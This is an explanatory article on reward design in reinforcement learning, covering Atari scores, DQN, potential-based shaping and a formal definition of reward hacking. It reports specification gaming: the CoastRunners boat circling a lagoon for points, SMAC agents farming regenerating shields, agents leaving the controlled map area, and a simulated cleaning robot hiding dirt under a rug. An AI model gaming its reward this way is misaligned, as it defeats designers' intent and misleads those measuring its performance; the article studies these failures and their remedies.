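# Reward specification in games: why maximising the score fails and what is used instead

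## Rewards, game scores and why Atari made score the default

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step, and training favours behaviour that produces the highest total. Reward specification is the choice of that rule. Video games are convenient for studying it because they take little computing power to run and many already keep a score that seems to measure how well the player is doing.

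### Reinforcement learning in one game

Breakout, which Atari sold for its 2600 home console, has a bat at the bottom of the screen, a ball, and a wall of bricks at the top. The player moves the bat to keep the ball in play, and every brick the ball knocks out adds to the score. The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. An agent that sees only the screen usually uses the last few images as the state, because one image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. An *action* is a joystick movement. The *reward* after each action is the number of points just scored, which is zero unless the ball has knocked out a brick. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

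Training does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, write as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward on the next step, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step into the future.

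Suppose the agent can play a safe shot that knocks out one brick for one point on the next step and earns nothing after that, or a shot through a gap that earns nothing for three steps and then one point on each of the next three. With γ = 0.9, the safe shot has a return of 1 and the shot through the gap has a return of 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or 1.98. With γ = 0.5, the safe shot still has a return of 1, but the shot through the gap has only 0.22. Changing γ changes the best policy even though the points stay the same, so the discount factor is as much a part of the specification as the points are. Atari agents have commonly used γ = 0.99, which makes a point 100 steps away count for about 0.37 and a point 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. An agent that acts 15 times a second takes 1,000 steps in little more than a minute.

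*Back to Basics* (2018) distinguishes two main families of methods for finding a good policy. Q-learning methods train a network to predict the return of each action, then take the action with the highest prediction. Examples are the deep Q-network (DQN) and Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) belongs to the second family, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

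Q-learning gradually assigns credit for hitting a brick to the bat movements that led to it. Suppose the network predicts a return of 1.0 for moving left. The agent moves left, scores nothing, and lands in a state where the best available action has a predicted return of 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corrected estimate for moving left is the reward plus the discounted prediction, 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and training moves the network's prediction towards this value. Over many repetitions, the value of hitting a brick spreads back to earlier movements. The agent has to hit a brick before this can happen, and early in training it does so by chance because it picks most of its moves at random.

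### How the score became the reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the platform that made this a standard experiment. The software wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with more than 500 games, and gives dozens of those games the same interface. The agent sends one of 18 joystick actions and gets back a screen image and a reward, which is typically the change in score from one frame to the next.

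Bellemare and colleagues used existing games because they wanted tasks from an independent party, since researchers who build their own test problems tend to build ones that suit their methods. Using each game's own score made the reward independent too, and meant that nobody had to write dozens of reward functions by hand. In discussing how to compare agents with people, however, they acknowledge that humans often play without trying to maximise the score.

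A year later a team at DeepMind put a neural network on the platform. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on seven games with the same architecture and practically the same settings throughout. The network received the screen pixels, the change in score and a signal when the game ended, and nothing about the rules. The average scores came out as follows:

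| Game | Random play | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The human column gives the median score after about two hours of play on each game. The paper calls the player an "expert", which is generous given so little practice and a losing score of −3 in Pong. The comparison with earlier learning methods is more informative. The best of them had reached 6 in Breakout and −17 in Pong.

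Mnih and colleagues trained their agent on a simplified version of the score. Because point scales differ enormously between games, they replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 during training, so that they could use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. The agent learns to maximise the number of scoring events, but the researchers then grade it on points. In Breakout and Pong, the two measures are similar enough that this makes little difference.

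In 2015, DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature*, and its results reached the general public. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and that on more than half it closed over 75% of the gap between random play and a professional games tester. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks and knock them out from the back. It learned this by maximising a discounted sum of rewards based on the score, with no separate reward for tunnelling.

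After that, researchers used score by default. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) claims that most reinforcement learning publications since the platform's release had used it for their evidence. That is probably an overstatement, but the platform had certainly spread, and in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) were already worried that research groups evaluated their agents in too many different ways.

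In 2020, an agent called Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, presents the Atari work as a history running from DQN to that result. But the benchmark is modest. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes it as the scores of non-expert players, and on some games the human records are far higher.

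The score worked so well in Breakout and Pong because points come often, they come soon after the action that earned them, and there is hardly any way to get them except by playing well. The random-play column gives a rough idea of how often points come. An agent pressing buttons at random in Breakout still knocks out about one brick a game. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so an average of −20.4 means that random play wins a point roughly every other game, and each lost point is feedback too. A low score in that column doesn't rule out learning, though, since random play scored nothing in Enduro, a driving game, and DQN still learned it. The link between points and good play matters just as much. A brick is gone once the ball has hit it, so it can't be scored again, and in Pong the only way to gain a point is to get the ball past the opponent.

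### Where the score fails

A score that lacks any of those properties causes problems. It can, for example, reward the wrong behaviour. In the boat race CoastRunners, an agent could keep collecting points indefinitely without finishing the course. There were hints of this on the Atari too. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier evolutionary method, trained repeatedly on identical runs of a game, whose strategies exploited design flaws in several titles. High reward obtained through behaviour the designer did not intend is usually called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such surprises and others from across machine learning, illustrates it with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards.

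The score can also come too rarely or too late. Montezuma's Revenge, on which DQN never scored a point, is the famous example of a score that comes too rarely. *Agent57* (2020) gives Skiing as an example of one that comes too late. The player skis downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The only reward comes at the bottom of the slope and depends on the total time. Missing a gate near the top therefore makes the final reward only slightly worse. That effect is mixed in with the effects of every other turn, and discounting shrinks it further.

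Some games have no score, or none that tracks what the player is trying to do. Open-world games such as Minecraft let people build a house or explore without scoring how well they do it. Sutton and Barto make the same point by contrasting a high score in a well-defined game, which translates easily into a reward, with a household robot's skilful performance of a complex set of chores, which does not.

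### The right optimum and a learnable signal

The score in Atari Tennis rewards the intended behaviour, since a player who wins points scores higher than one who stands still. Bellemare and colleagues nevertheless found that an agent that did nothing outscored their learning agents, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. They also had to cap the length of some games, since a player who never serves in Tennis can make a match last indefinitely. The learning agents failed to find the best policy because winning a single point takes a fairly elaborate sequence of movements, whereas almost any simple way of staying out of the rally avoids losing one.

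So a reward can fail because the policy that maximises it is not the one the designer intended, or because an agent cannot learn that policy. Either problem can occur without the other, and they need different remedies. More training may solve the problem in Tennis, but in the boat race it would only make an agent better at collecting points.

Sutton and Barto would reward a chess agent only for winning, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. A reward for winning has the right optimum by construction, but it gives a beginner no feedback until the game ends. The obvious way to give feedback sooner is to reward captures, which are frequent and immediate.

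One of their exercises shows that a reward based only on the final goal can still miss the intended optimum. A robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because, as long as it eventually escapes, its return is 1 whether it takes ten steps or a thousand. A reward of −1 for every step makes those returns −10 and −1,000, so faster escapes earn higher returns.

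A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step, and a *dense reward* gives feedback at most steps. The difference is one of degree, and counting steps is a slightly crude way to measure it. Breakout's reward is also zero on most steps, but an agent will come across nonzero rewards whatever it does. Catacora Ocana and colleagues therefore define sparsity by the chance that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random will find any reward. When that chance is close to zero, every policy the agent tries returns zero, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another and keeps acting at random. According to *Never Give Up*, a 2020 paper on exploration, agents that use simple random exploration, as DQN did, do remarkably well with dense rewards but can fail to learn anything with sparse ones.

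A *proxy reward* is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the real goal, such as forward motion for a robot that is supposed to learn to walk. Proxies are attractive because they are usually dense, but Sutton and Barto warn that well-meant rewards for intermediate goals may produce an agent that never reaches the overall goal. But they also cite experiments in which an agent with limited time, computing power and information sometimes got closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for something different. They compare this to taste in animals, which cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods and have evolved to seek certain flavours instead. This works well as long as the available food resembles what their ancestors ate.

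## CoastRunners and StarCraft skirmishes: points that can be collected forever

The best-known example of a score that rewards the wrong behaviour is the boat race in the browser game CoastRunners. The original account is a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play the game try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game doesn't directly reward progress along the course. It gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the targets reappear a while after a boat knocks them over.

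OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. This was reasonable because a boat that follows the route passes the targets, so a person playing the game earns points as they advance.

The agent that OpenAI trained found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

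The post gives no raw scores and doesn't name the training algorithm. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the 20 percent margin compares players with different aims. The comparison with a completed race is more telling, because it means that not finishing was the better choice by the standard of the agent's reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for measuring and training agents. The confusion is understandable, since the habit of using the score as the reward came from Atari research. Dharna and colleagues also point out that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. To see the problem, a designer would have had to look at where the targets were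 and how soon they came back, as well as at the scoring rule.

### What an endless loop is worth

A loop of small rewards can be worth more than a single large reward. Suppose that finishing the race takes 50 steps and earns 100 points once, while a lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and earns 10 points, and the boat can circle forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing the race is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5. The laps are worth 10 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …), or about 94.6.

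Changing the discount factor doesn't help:

| Discount factor | Value of racing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.98 | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 94.6 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 994.5 |

With these numbers, circling has a higher discounted return than racing at every discount factor. A low factor favours circling because the first lap earns points sooner than the finish does, and a high one favours it because the later laps keep their value and never end. The two returns are closest at a factor of around 0.98.

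A bigger prize for finishing would work, but how big it needs to be depends on the discount factor. A prize of 157 points is just enough at 0.99, and at 0.999 it has to be more than 1,045.

A time limit would not stop the agent from circling. If every run ends after 100 steps, ten laps are worth 60.0, slightly less than the race. But circling for 50 steps and then racing to the finish is worth 74.0, if the course still takes 50 steps from the lagoon. The agent would finish every race, as the designer wanted, but only after circling for as long as the limit allowed.

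### Paying for damage in StarCraft

A similar loop appeared in a benchmark whose designers had written the reward themselves. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles built on the strategy game StarCraft II. The benchmark, usually called SMAC, leaves out the full game's economy and construction. A separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only what is near that soldier, while the game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy. The agents must learn to work as a team, for example by concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time.

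The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) measures success by the share of battles won. A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. SMAC has an option to reward agents only for the result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default it uses a denser reward that also gives points for damaging and killing enemies.

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) describe how SMAC calculates its reward in their paper on *SMAClite*, a faster imitation of the benchmark. After each step, all the agents receive the same reward, equal to the number of health and shield points the enemy side has just lost, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC then scales the reward so that the total for a battle should lie between 0 and 20.

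The problem arose with the Protoss, a playable race whose units have shields on top of their health. A shield grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while. In an account written for Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan describes how agents that had the chance to finish off a Protoss unit held back, let its shield recover and then attacked it again, over and over.

Suppose the enemy side has five units, each with 150 combined health and shield points. A straightforward win earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory, for a total of 1,000, which the scaling reduces to 20. If the agents let 50 shield points regenerate and remove them again, they earn another 50 points before scaling. Doing this four times earns as much as the victory bonus, and the agents can still collect that bonus if they leave enough time to win. Michalski and colleagues note that the total for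 a battle can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

Samvelyan's account gives no win rates, so it's unclear how many battles teams lost because of this behaviour. A team could farm shields for a while and still win, which would look fine on the benchmark's own measure, or it could misjudge the time and lose a battle it could have won. In either case, the reward no longer measured how well the team was fighting.

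Rewarding only victory also led to an exploit. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without the extra rewards. The rewards went up during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. The built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over. The researchers changed the software so that it no longer handed over control. In this case the reward was for the right thing, and the mistake was in the simulator. The shield exploit would remain even in a perfect simulator, because StarCraft shields are supposed to grow back.

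### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Adding rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn is called *reward shaping*, and it had caused problems long before StarCraft II. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

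Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short road. The bicycle moves along four positions and then reaches a goal worth 100 points. Each step that doesn't reach the goal loses 1 point, and future rewards are not discounted. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. A bicycle that does this forever will eventually collect more points than the goal is worth.

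Klassen's slides explain the solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus an extra amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its return. This is *potential-based shaping*. The extra reward is positive when the agent moves to a sufficiently more promising state and negative when it moves back.

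The four positions on the bicycle's road could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, because the bicycle loses the 3 points it gained as well as the usual 1. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation works for any sequence of states. After three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

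[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens to γ²Φ(s₂). All that remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle terms disappear like the sections of a folding telescope. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case for a run of N steps:

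return with shaping = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term, Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent can't affect it. If the run goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, and so does the other term. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

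The result depends on the γ in the formula. Suppose the designer left it out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a discount factor of 0.99. Moving from a potential of 0 to one of 3 would earn 3 points. Moving back on the next step would lose 3 points, but discounting would reduce this loss to 2.97. Each round trip would produce a small net gain, so the agent would again have a reason to go in circles.

Klassen's slides give another proof of the result, closer to how Q-learning compares actions. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the true value of every action in state s. Subtracting the same number from every value doesn't change which is largest, so the best action stays the same.

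### What happens when the game ends

Most games end, and when they do, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. Different endings can have different potentials, and the agent's actions affect which ending it reaches. Grześ gives an example with two endings. The good one gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the bad one gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gets 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the good ending and 990 for the bad one. The shaping here makes the agent choose wrongly for any discount factor above about 0.1.

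The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the run ends. In the example, the good ending then gives a reward of 100 and the bad one gives none, as before. The same rule applies when a time limit cuts the run short, so the last state gets a potential of zero for that run, even if it has a different potential in runs that continue past it.

The agent therefore has to give back on its last step whatever potential it has built up. An agent that makes steady progress towards the goal receives a large deduction just as it arrives, but this only cancels what it received on the way, and it still gets the reward for reaching the goal.

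Grześ shows that the condition also matters when several agents learn together. In one of his examples, two agents can reach endings with rewards of +10, +9 or −10. If the designer gives the −10 ending a large enough potential, going there becomes an equilibrium, which it was not without shaping. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Setting the potential of every ending to zero removes the problem.

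### Charging for the shields that grow back

The StarCraft reward could use the same idea. The potential would be the number of health and shield points the enemy is missing. Damage raises this number and regeneration lowers it, so the agents would lose points when a shield grows back.

Take an invented enemy with 60 health and shield points in total, 50 of them in its shield, and suppose that the shield can grow back in a single step. The agents could kill it in two steps, but they let the shield recover first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards for damage and the potential-based rewards are as follows, leaving out the bonuses for killing and winning:

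| Step | What happens | Reward for damage | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agents remove 50 points | 50 | 49.5 |
| 2 | The shield grows back | 0 | −50 |
| 3 | The agents remove 50 points again | 50 | 49.5 |
| 4 | They remove the last 10 and the battle ends | 10 | −50 |
| Discounted total | | 108.7 | 0 |

Killing the enemy in two steps would earn a discounted total of 59.9 for damage, so SMAC's kind of reward favours the four-step version. The potential-based total is zero in both cases, so the comparison depends on the bonuses for the kill and the victory, 210 points together. These are worth 207.9 after two steps and 203.8 after four, which makes the quicker kill better. This holds for a team of agents as well as for one, because the sum depends only on the sequence of states, not on who chose the actions.

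This is a worked illustration, and SMAC's designers did something different. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched the shield exploit, but don't explain how. The benchmark's reward is still based on damage. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same reward components (damage, kills and victory) and the same bonuses of 10 and 200.

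### What potential-based shaping does not fix

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly an agent will find it. That speed depends heavily on the choice of potential. The ideal potential is the best return the agent could get from each state. Every best action would then have a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. But a designer would have to solve the problem first to know those returns.

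In practice designers use a rough estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The researchers guessed that the agent would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. A guess like this is easy in an empty grid but much harder in a game where the agent sometimes has to move away from the goal to reach it.

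Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates during learning as an agent without it whose initial Q-values include the potentials. The extra rewards therefore act as first guesses about which states are good. The agent saves time if the guesses are good and has to unlearn them if they are bad.

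The benefit can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, a much more complicated system than the grids used in most earlier studies. Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but it was considerably less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards. This may be more useful than the added speed to a designer who has to tune those rewards by hand.

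A more serious limitation is that the theorem preserves the best policy under the original reward, whatever that reward is. Suppose OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score and added potential-based rewards for progress along the course. In the invented example, circling is worth 34.1 points more than racing. The shaping would change both values by the same amount and leave the difference at 34.1. For the shaping to help, OpenAI would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing.

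*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested this combination of correct shaping and a wrong goal. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a sensor that counts only the squares that don't look dirty, so the robot can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug. Osei added potential-based shaping that guided the robot towards the dirt, and towards the bin once it was carrying some. After 500 training runs, the robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

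Osei then trained another robot with a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding some at the end, and showed it examples of dirt going into the bin. This robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The experiment used a single layout, and the penalty worked because Osei knew in advance exactly how the robot could cheat. OpenAI's researchers discovered the lagoon loop in CoastRunners only after they had trained an agent that used it. OpenAI's suggestions in 2016 included learning from human feedback and inferring a common-sense goal from many similar games, both of which are meant to get the goal right from the start.

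### When a substitute reward is safe

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They define it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. This is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which also covers harmless tricks.

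Their test compares policies in pairs. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. In CoastRunners, π races to the finish and π′ circles in the lagoon. In SMAC, if the true reward is winning, π could win quickly and π′ could collect points from shields until time runs out, provided those points exceed the bonuses it loses.

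Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. The kitchen adds at most 1 point, so the owner never prefers a set of rooms that the proxy scores lower.

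Small changes in what the owner values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner and the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the owner would prefer a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen.

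These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Policies in reinforcement learning usually involve chance, which makes safety much harder to achieve. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen was safe under that assumption, but it becomes hackable when chance is allowed. A robot that always cleans just the attic averages 1 on this proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten averages 0.9. The first robot scores higher, even though it is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 1.9 on average.

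Skalse and colleagues' main result is that a proxy reward can almost always be hacked. If the agent can use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same return, or both rank all policies in the same order. A constant reward is useless for training, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write down as the true reward.

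The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can mix these two, playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its average return under each reward rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest. Any other policy therefore has the same return as one of these mixtures under the true reward, and the same return as a possibly different one under the proxy. If the first mixture had λ = 0.4 and the second had λ = 0.6, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would be better than the policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, which would make the pair hackable. The two values of λ must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same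 order. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for policies that can't remember a coin toss, but the conclusion is the same.

Unlike SMAC's reward for damage, potential-based shaping passes this test, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount and so preserves their ranking. The result is less restrictive if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, since a useful unhackable pair of reward functions then always exists.

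Under this deliberately strict definition, a proxy is hackable if the two rewards rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and suggest that later work look for proxies that are safe in most cases, or safe under a limited amount of optimisation. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, trained agents on them, and found reward hacking in five.

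## Sonic the Hedgehog: agents that stop at a ledge or wall

In a racing or platform game the player has to get somewhere, so a designer who doesn't trust the score can reward forward motion instead. (In platform games the player runs and jumps across ledges and gaps, usually from left to right.) Software can read the player's position from the console's memory, and the reward is dense because the position changes at almost every step. Rewarding forward motion works well as long as the route to the goal runs forward, but it can make an agent stop where the route doubles back.

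### Games where forward motion was enough

Bhonker, Rozenberg and Hubara (2016), in *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment*, applied the Atari approach to the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console with more complicated games. One was F-Zero, a four-lap race in which the score changes only when the car completes a lap. A lap can last 30 seconds, or more than 450 actions, and DQN did no better than random play. The researchers then added the car's speed, which the game shows on screen, to the reward. Their agents soon learned to finish first.

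Speed has no direction, so a car driving fast the wrong way would also receive this reward. The reward probably worked because a car on a closed track can't stay fast for long without completing laps.

In Super Mario, DQN reached the end of the level when its reward was the game's own score, which surprised the researchers. Mario earns points for collecting coins and stomping on enemies, and these tend to appear to his right, so collecting points happened to take the agent towards the goal. Adding a bonus for being further to the right made training much faster, but the agent finished the level with either reward.

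### The Sonic benchmark

OpenAI chose a similar reward for a harder set of games. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark from 58 levels of three Sonic the Hedgehog games for the Sega Genesis. They set aside 11 levels to test whether an agent that had practised on the others would learn new ones faster. The agent sees the screen and acts about 15 times a second. An episode ends when Sonic finishes the level or loses a life, or after 4,500 steps (about five minutes).

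The reward has two parts. The larger part is proportional to Sonic's horizontal distance from the start, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points. The smaller part is a bonus for finishing, which starts at 1,000 points and falls steadily to zero at 4,500 steps. An agent that dies halfway along a level gets 4,500 points, and one that finishes after 1,500 steps gets 9,667. Moving left loses the points gained by moving right, so running back and forth earns nothing overall.

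Nichol and colleagues warn that immediate rewards can be deceptive, because Sonic often has to go backwards for a long time. In their example, the second act of Labyrinth Zone, Sonic has to run right, then left, then right again along a different path before he passes his previous furthest point. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, to complete the detour. During that time, the agent's total reward is lower than it was before the detour.

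### What a detour is worth

An invented ledge shows how this can stop an agent. To get past it, Sonic has to run left for 150 steps and then right for 150 steps along another route, which brings him level with the ledge again. From there he can run right indefinitely. Each step covers a third of a unit, each unit is worth one point, and the discount factor is 0.99, the value that OpenAI used for its PPO agent. The detour is then worth

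−⅓(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴⁹) + ⅓(γ¹⁵⁰ + γ¹⁵¹ + …) = −26.0 + 7.4 = −18.6

Standing still at the ledge is worth 0, which makes it the better of the two policies under the agent's reward. The agent has already found this policy, so more training won't help.

Without discounting, the agent would lose 50 points on the way out, regain them on the way back and gain more with every step after that. The agent stops because its training discounts future rewards, but the researchers grade it on the benchmark's official score, which has no discounting and is higher if the agent goes on. A higher discount factor would remove this conflict, though the agent would still have to find the route. In this example, the detour increases the discounted return once γ is above about 0.9954, and at 0.999 it is worth about 240 points.

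Nichol and colleagues changed the reward for their own agents, giving it only for increases in the furthest horizontal position reached in the current episode. An agent can therefore move left without losing reward. Each stretch of ground earns reward only once per episode, which avoids the problem of the bicycle that rode in circles. That problem would have returned if they had rewarded every step to the right and ignored every step to the left. They report that the change improved performance considerably.

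In the invented example, the detour is now worth 1.6 points and standing still is worth 0, so taking the detour is better. However, the agent receives none of those points until 300 steps have passed. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward gives no information about when or how to go back.

If the potential is Sonic's position, measured from the ledge, the original distance reward is potential-based shaping without the discount factor. That omission accounts for the whole loss of 18.6 points. The discounted totals along the detour are as follows:

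| Reward | After 150 steps left | Level with the ledge again | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, with a loss for moving left | −26.0 | −20.2 | −18.6 |
| New maximum distance only | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Exact potential-based form | −11.1 | 0 | 0 |

With the exact form, the detour and standing still have equal value, so any reward for finishing the level decides between them. This is the right answer in principle, but the margin is tiny. If the finish is 1,000 steps away, even a bonus of 1,000 points is worth only 0.04 at the ledge. Nichol and colleagues note in a footnote that discounting may prevent agents from making use of the finishing bonus at all. The detour also starts with a long run of losses under the exact form. The agent loses about a third of a point on the first step left, as it does under the ordinary distance reward. The reward for new maximum distance has no such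 theorem behind it, but in this example it favours the detour more clearly and doesn't punish an agent for trying it.

### Why an agent stalls

Agents can stop at the same ledge for different reasons, so a change that helps with one may not help with another. A penalty for retreating is the easiest cause to remove, because the designer only has to take it out of the reward. The same problem occurs with robots and in simulated mazes. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2020) describes how a reward for getting closer to a target can lead a robot into a dead end.

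*Keeping Your Distance* (2019) proposes a different remedy for such dead ends: keep the reward for closeness to the goal and add one for distance from the place where the agent gets stuck. The method estimates that place from where the agent's attempts end, because using a place fixed in advance might move the dead end somewhere else.

Even without the penalty, discounting remains a problem. The open ground would be worth 33.3 points if it lay straight ahead of the ledge, but it is worth only 1.6 behind a detour of 300 steps and 0.4 behind one of 450, the upper end of the range for Labyrinth Zone. With either detour, an agent that could pick up two points by staying near the ledge would do better to stay than to play the rest of the level.

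The agent can't learn that the detour is the best choice until it has tried it. Suppose an agent at the ledge goes left or right with equal probability at every step. It will need about 22,500 steps, on average, to get 150 steps away, because most of its moves cancel out. A Sonic episode lasts 4,500 steps. Sonic's momentum changes the exact figure, but an agent that picks a new random direction 15 times a second is badly suited to finding a long retreat.

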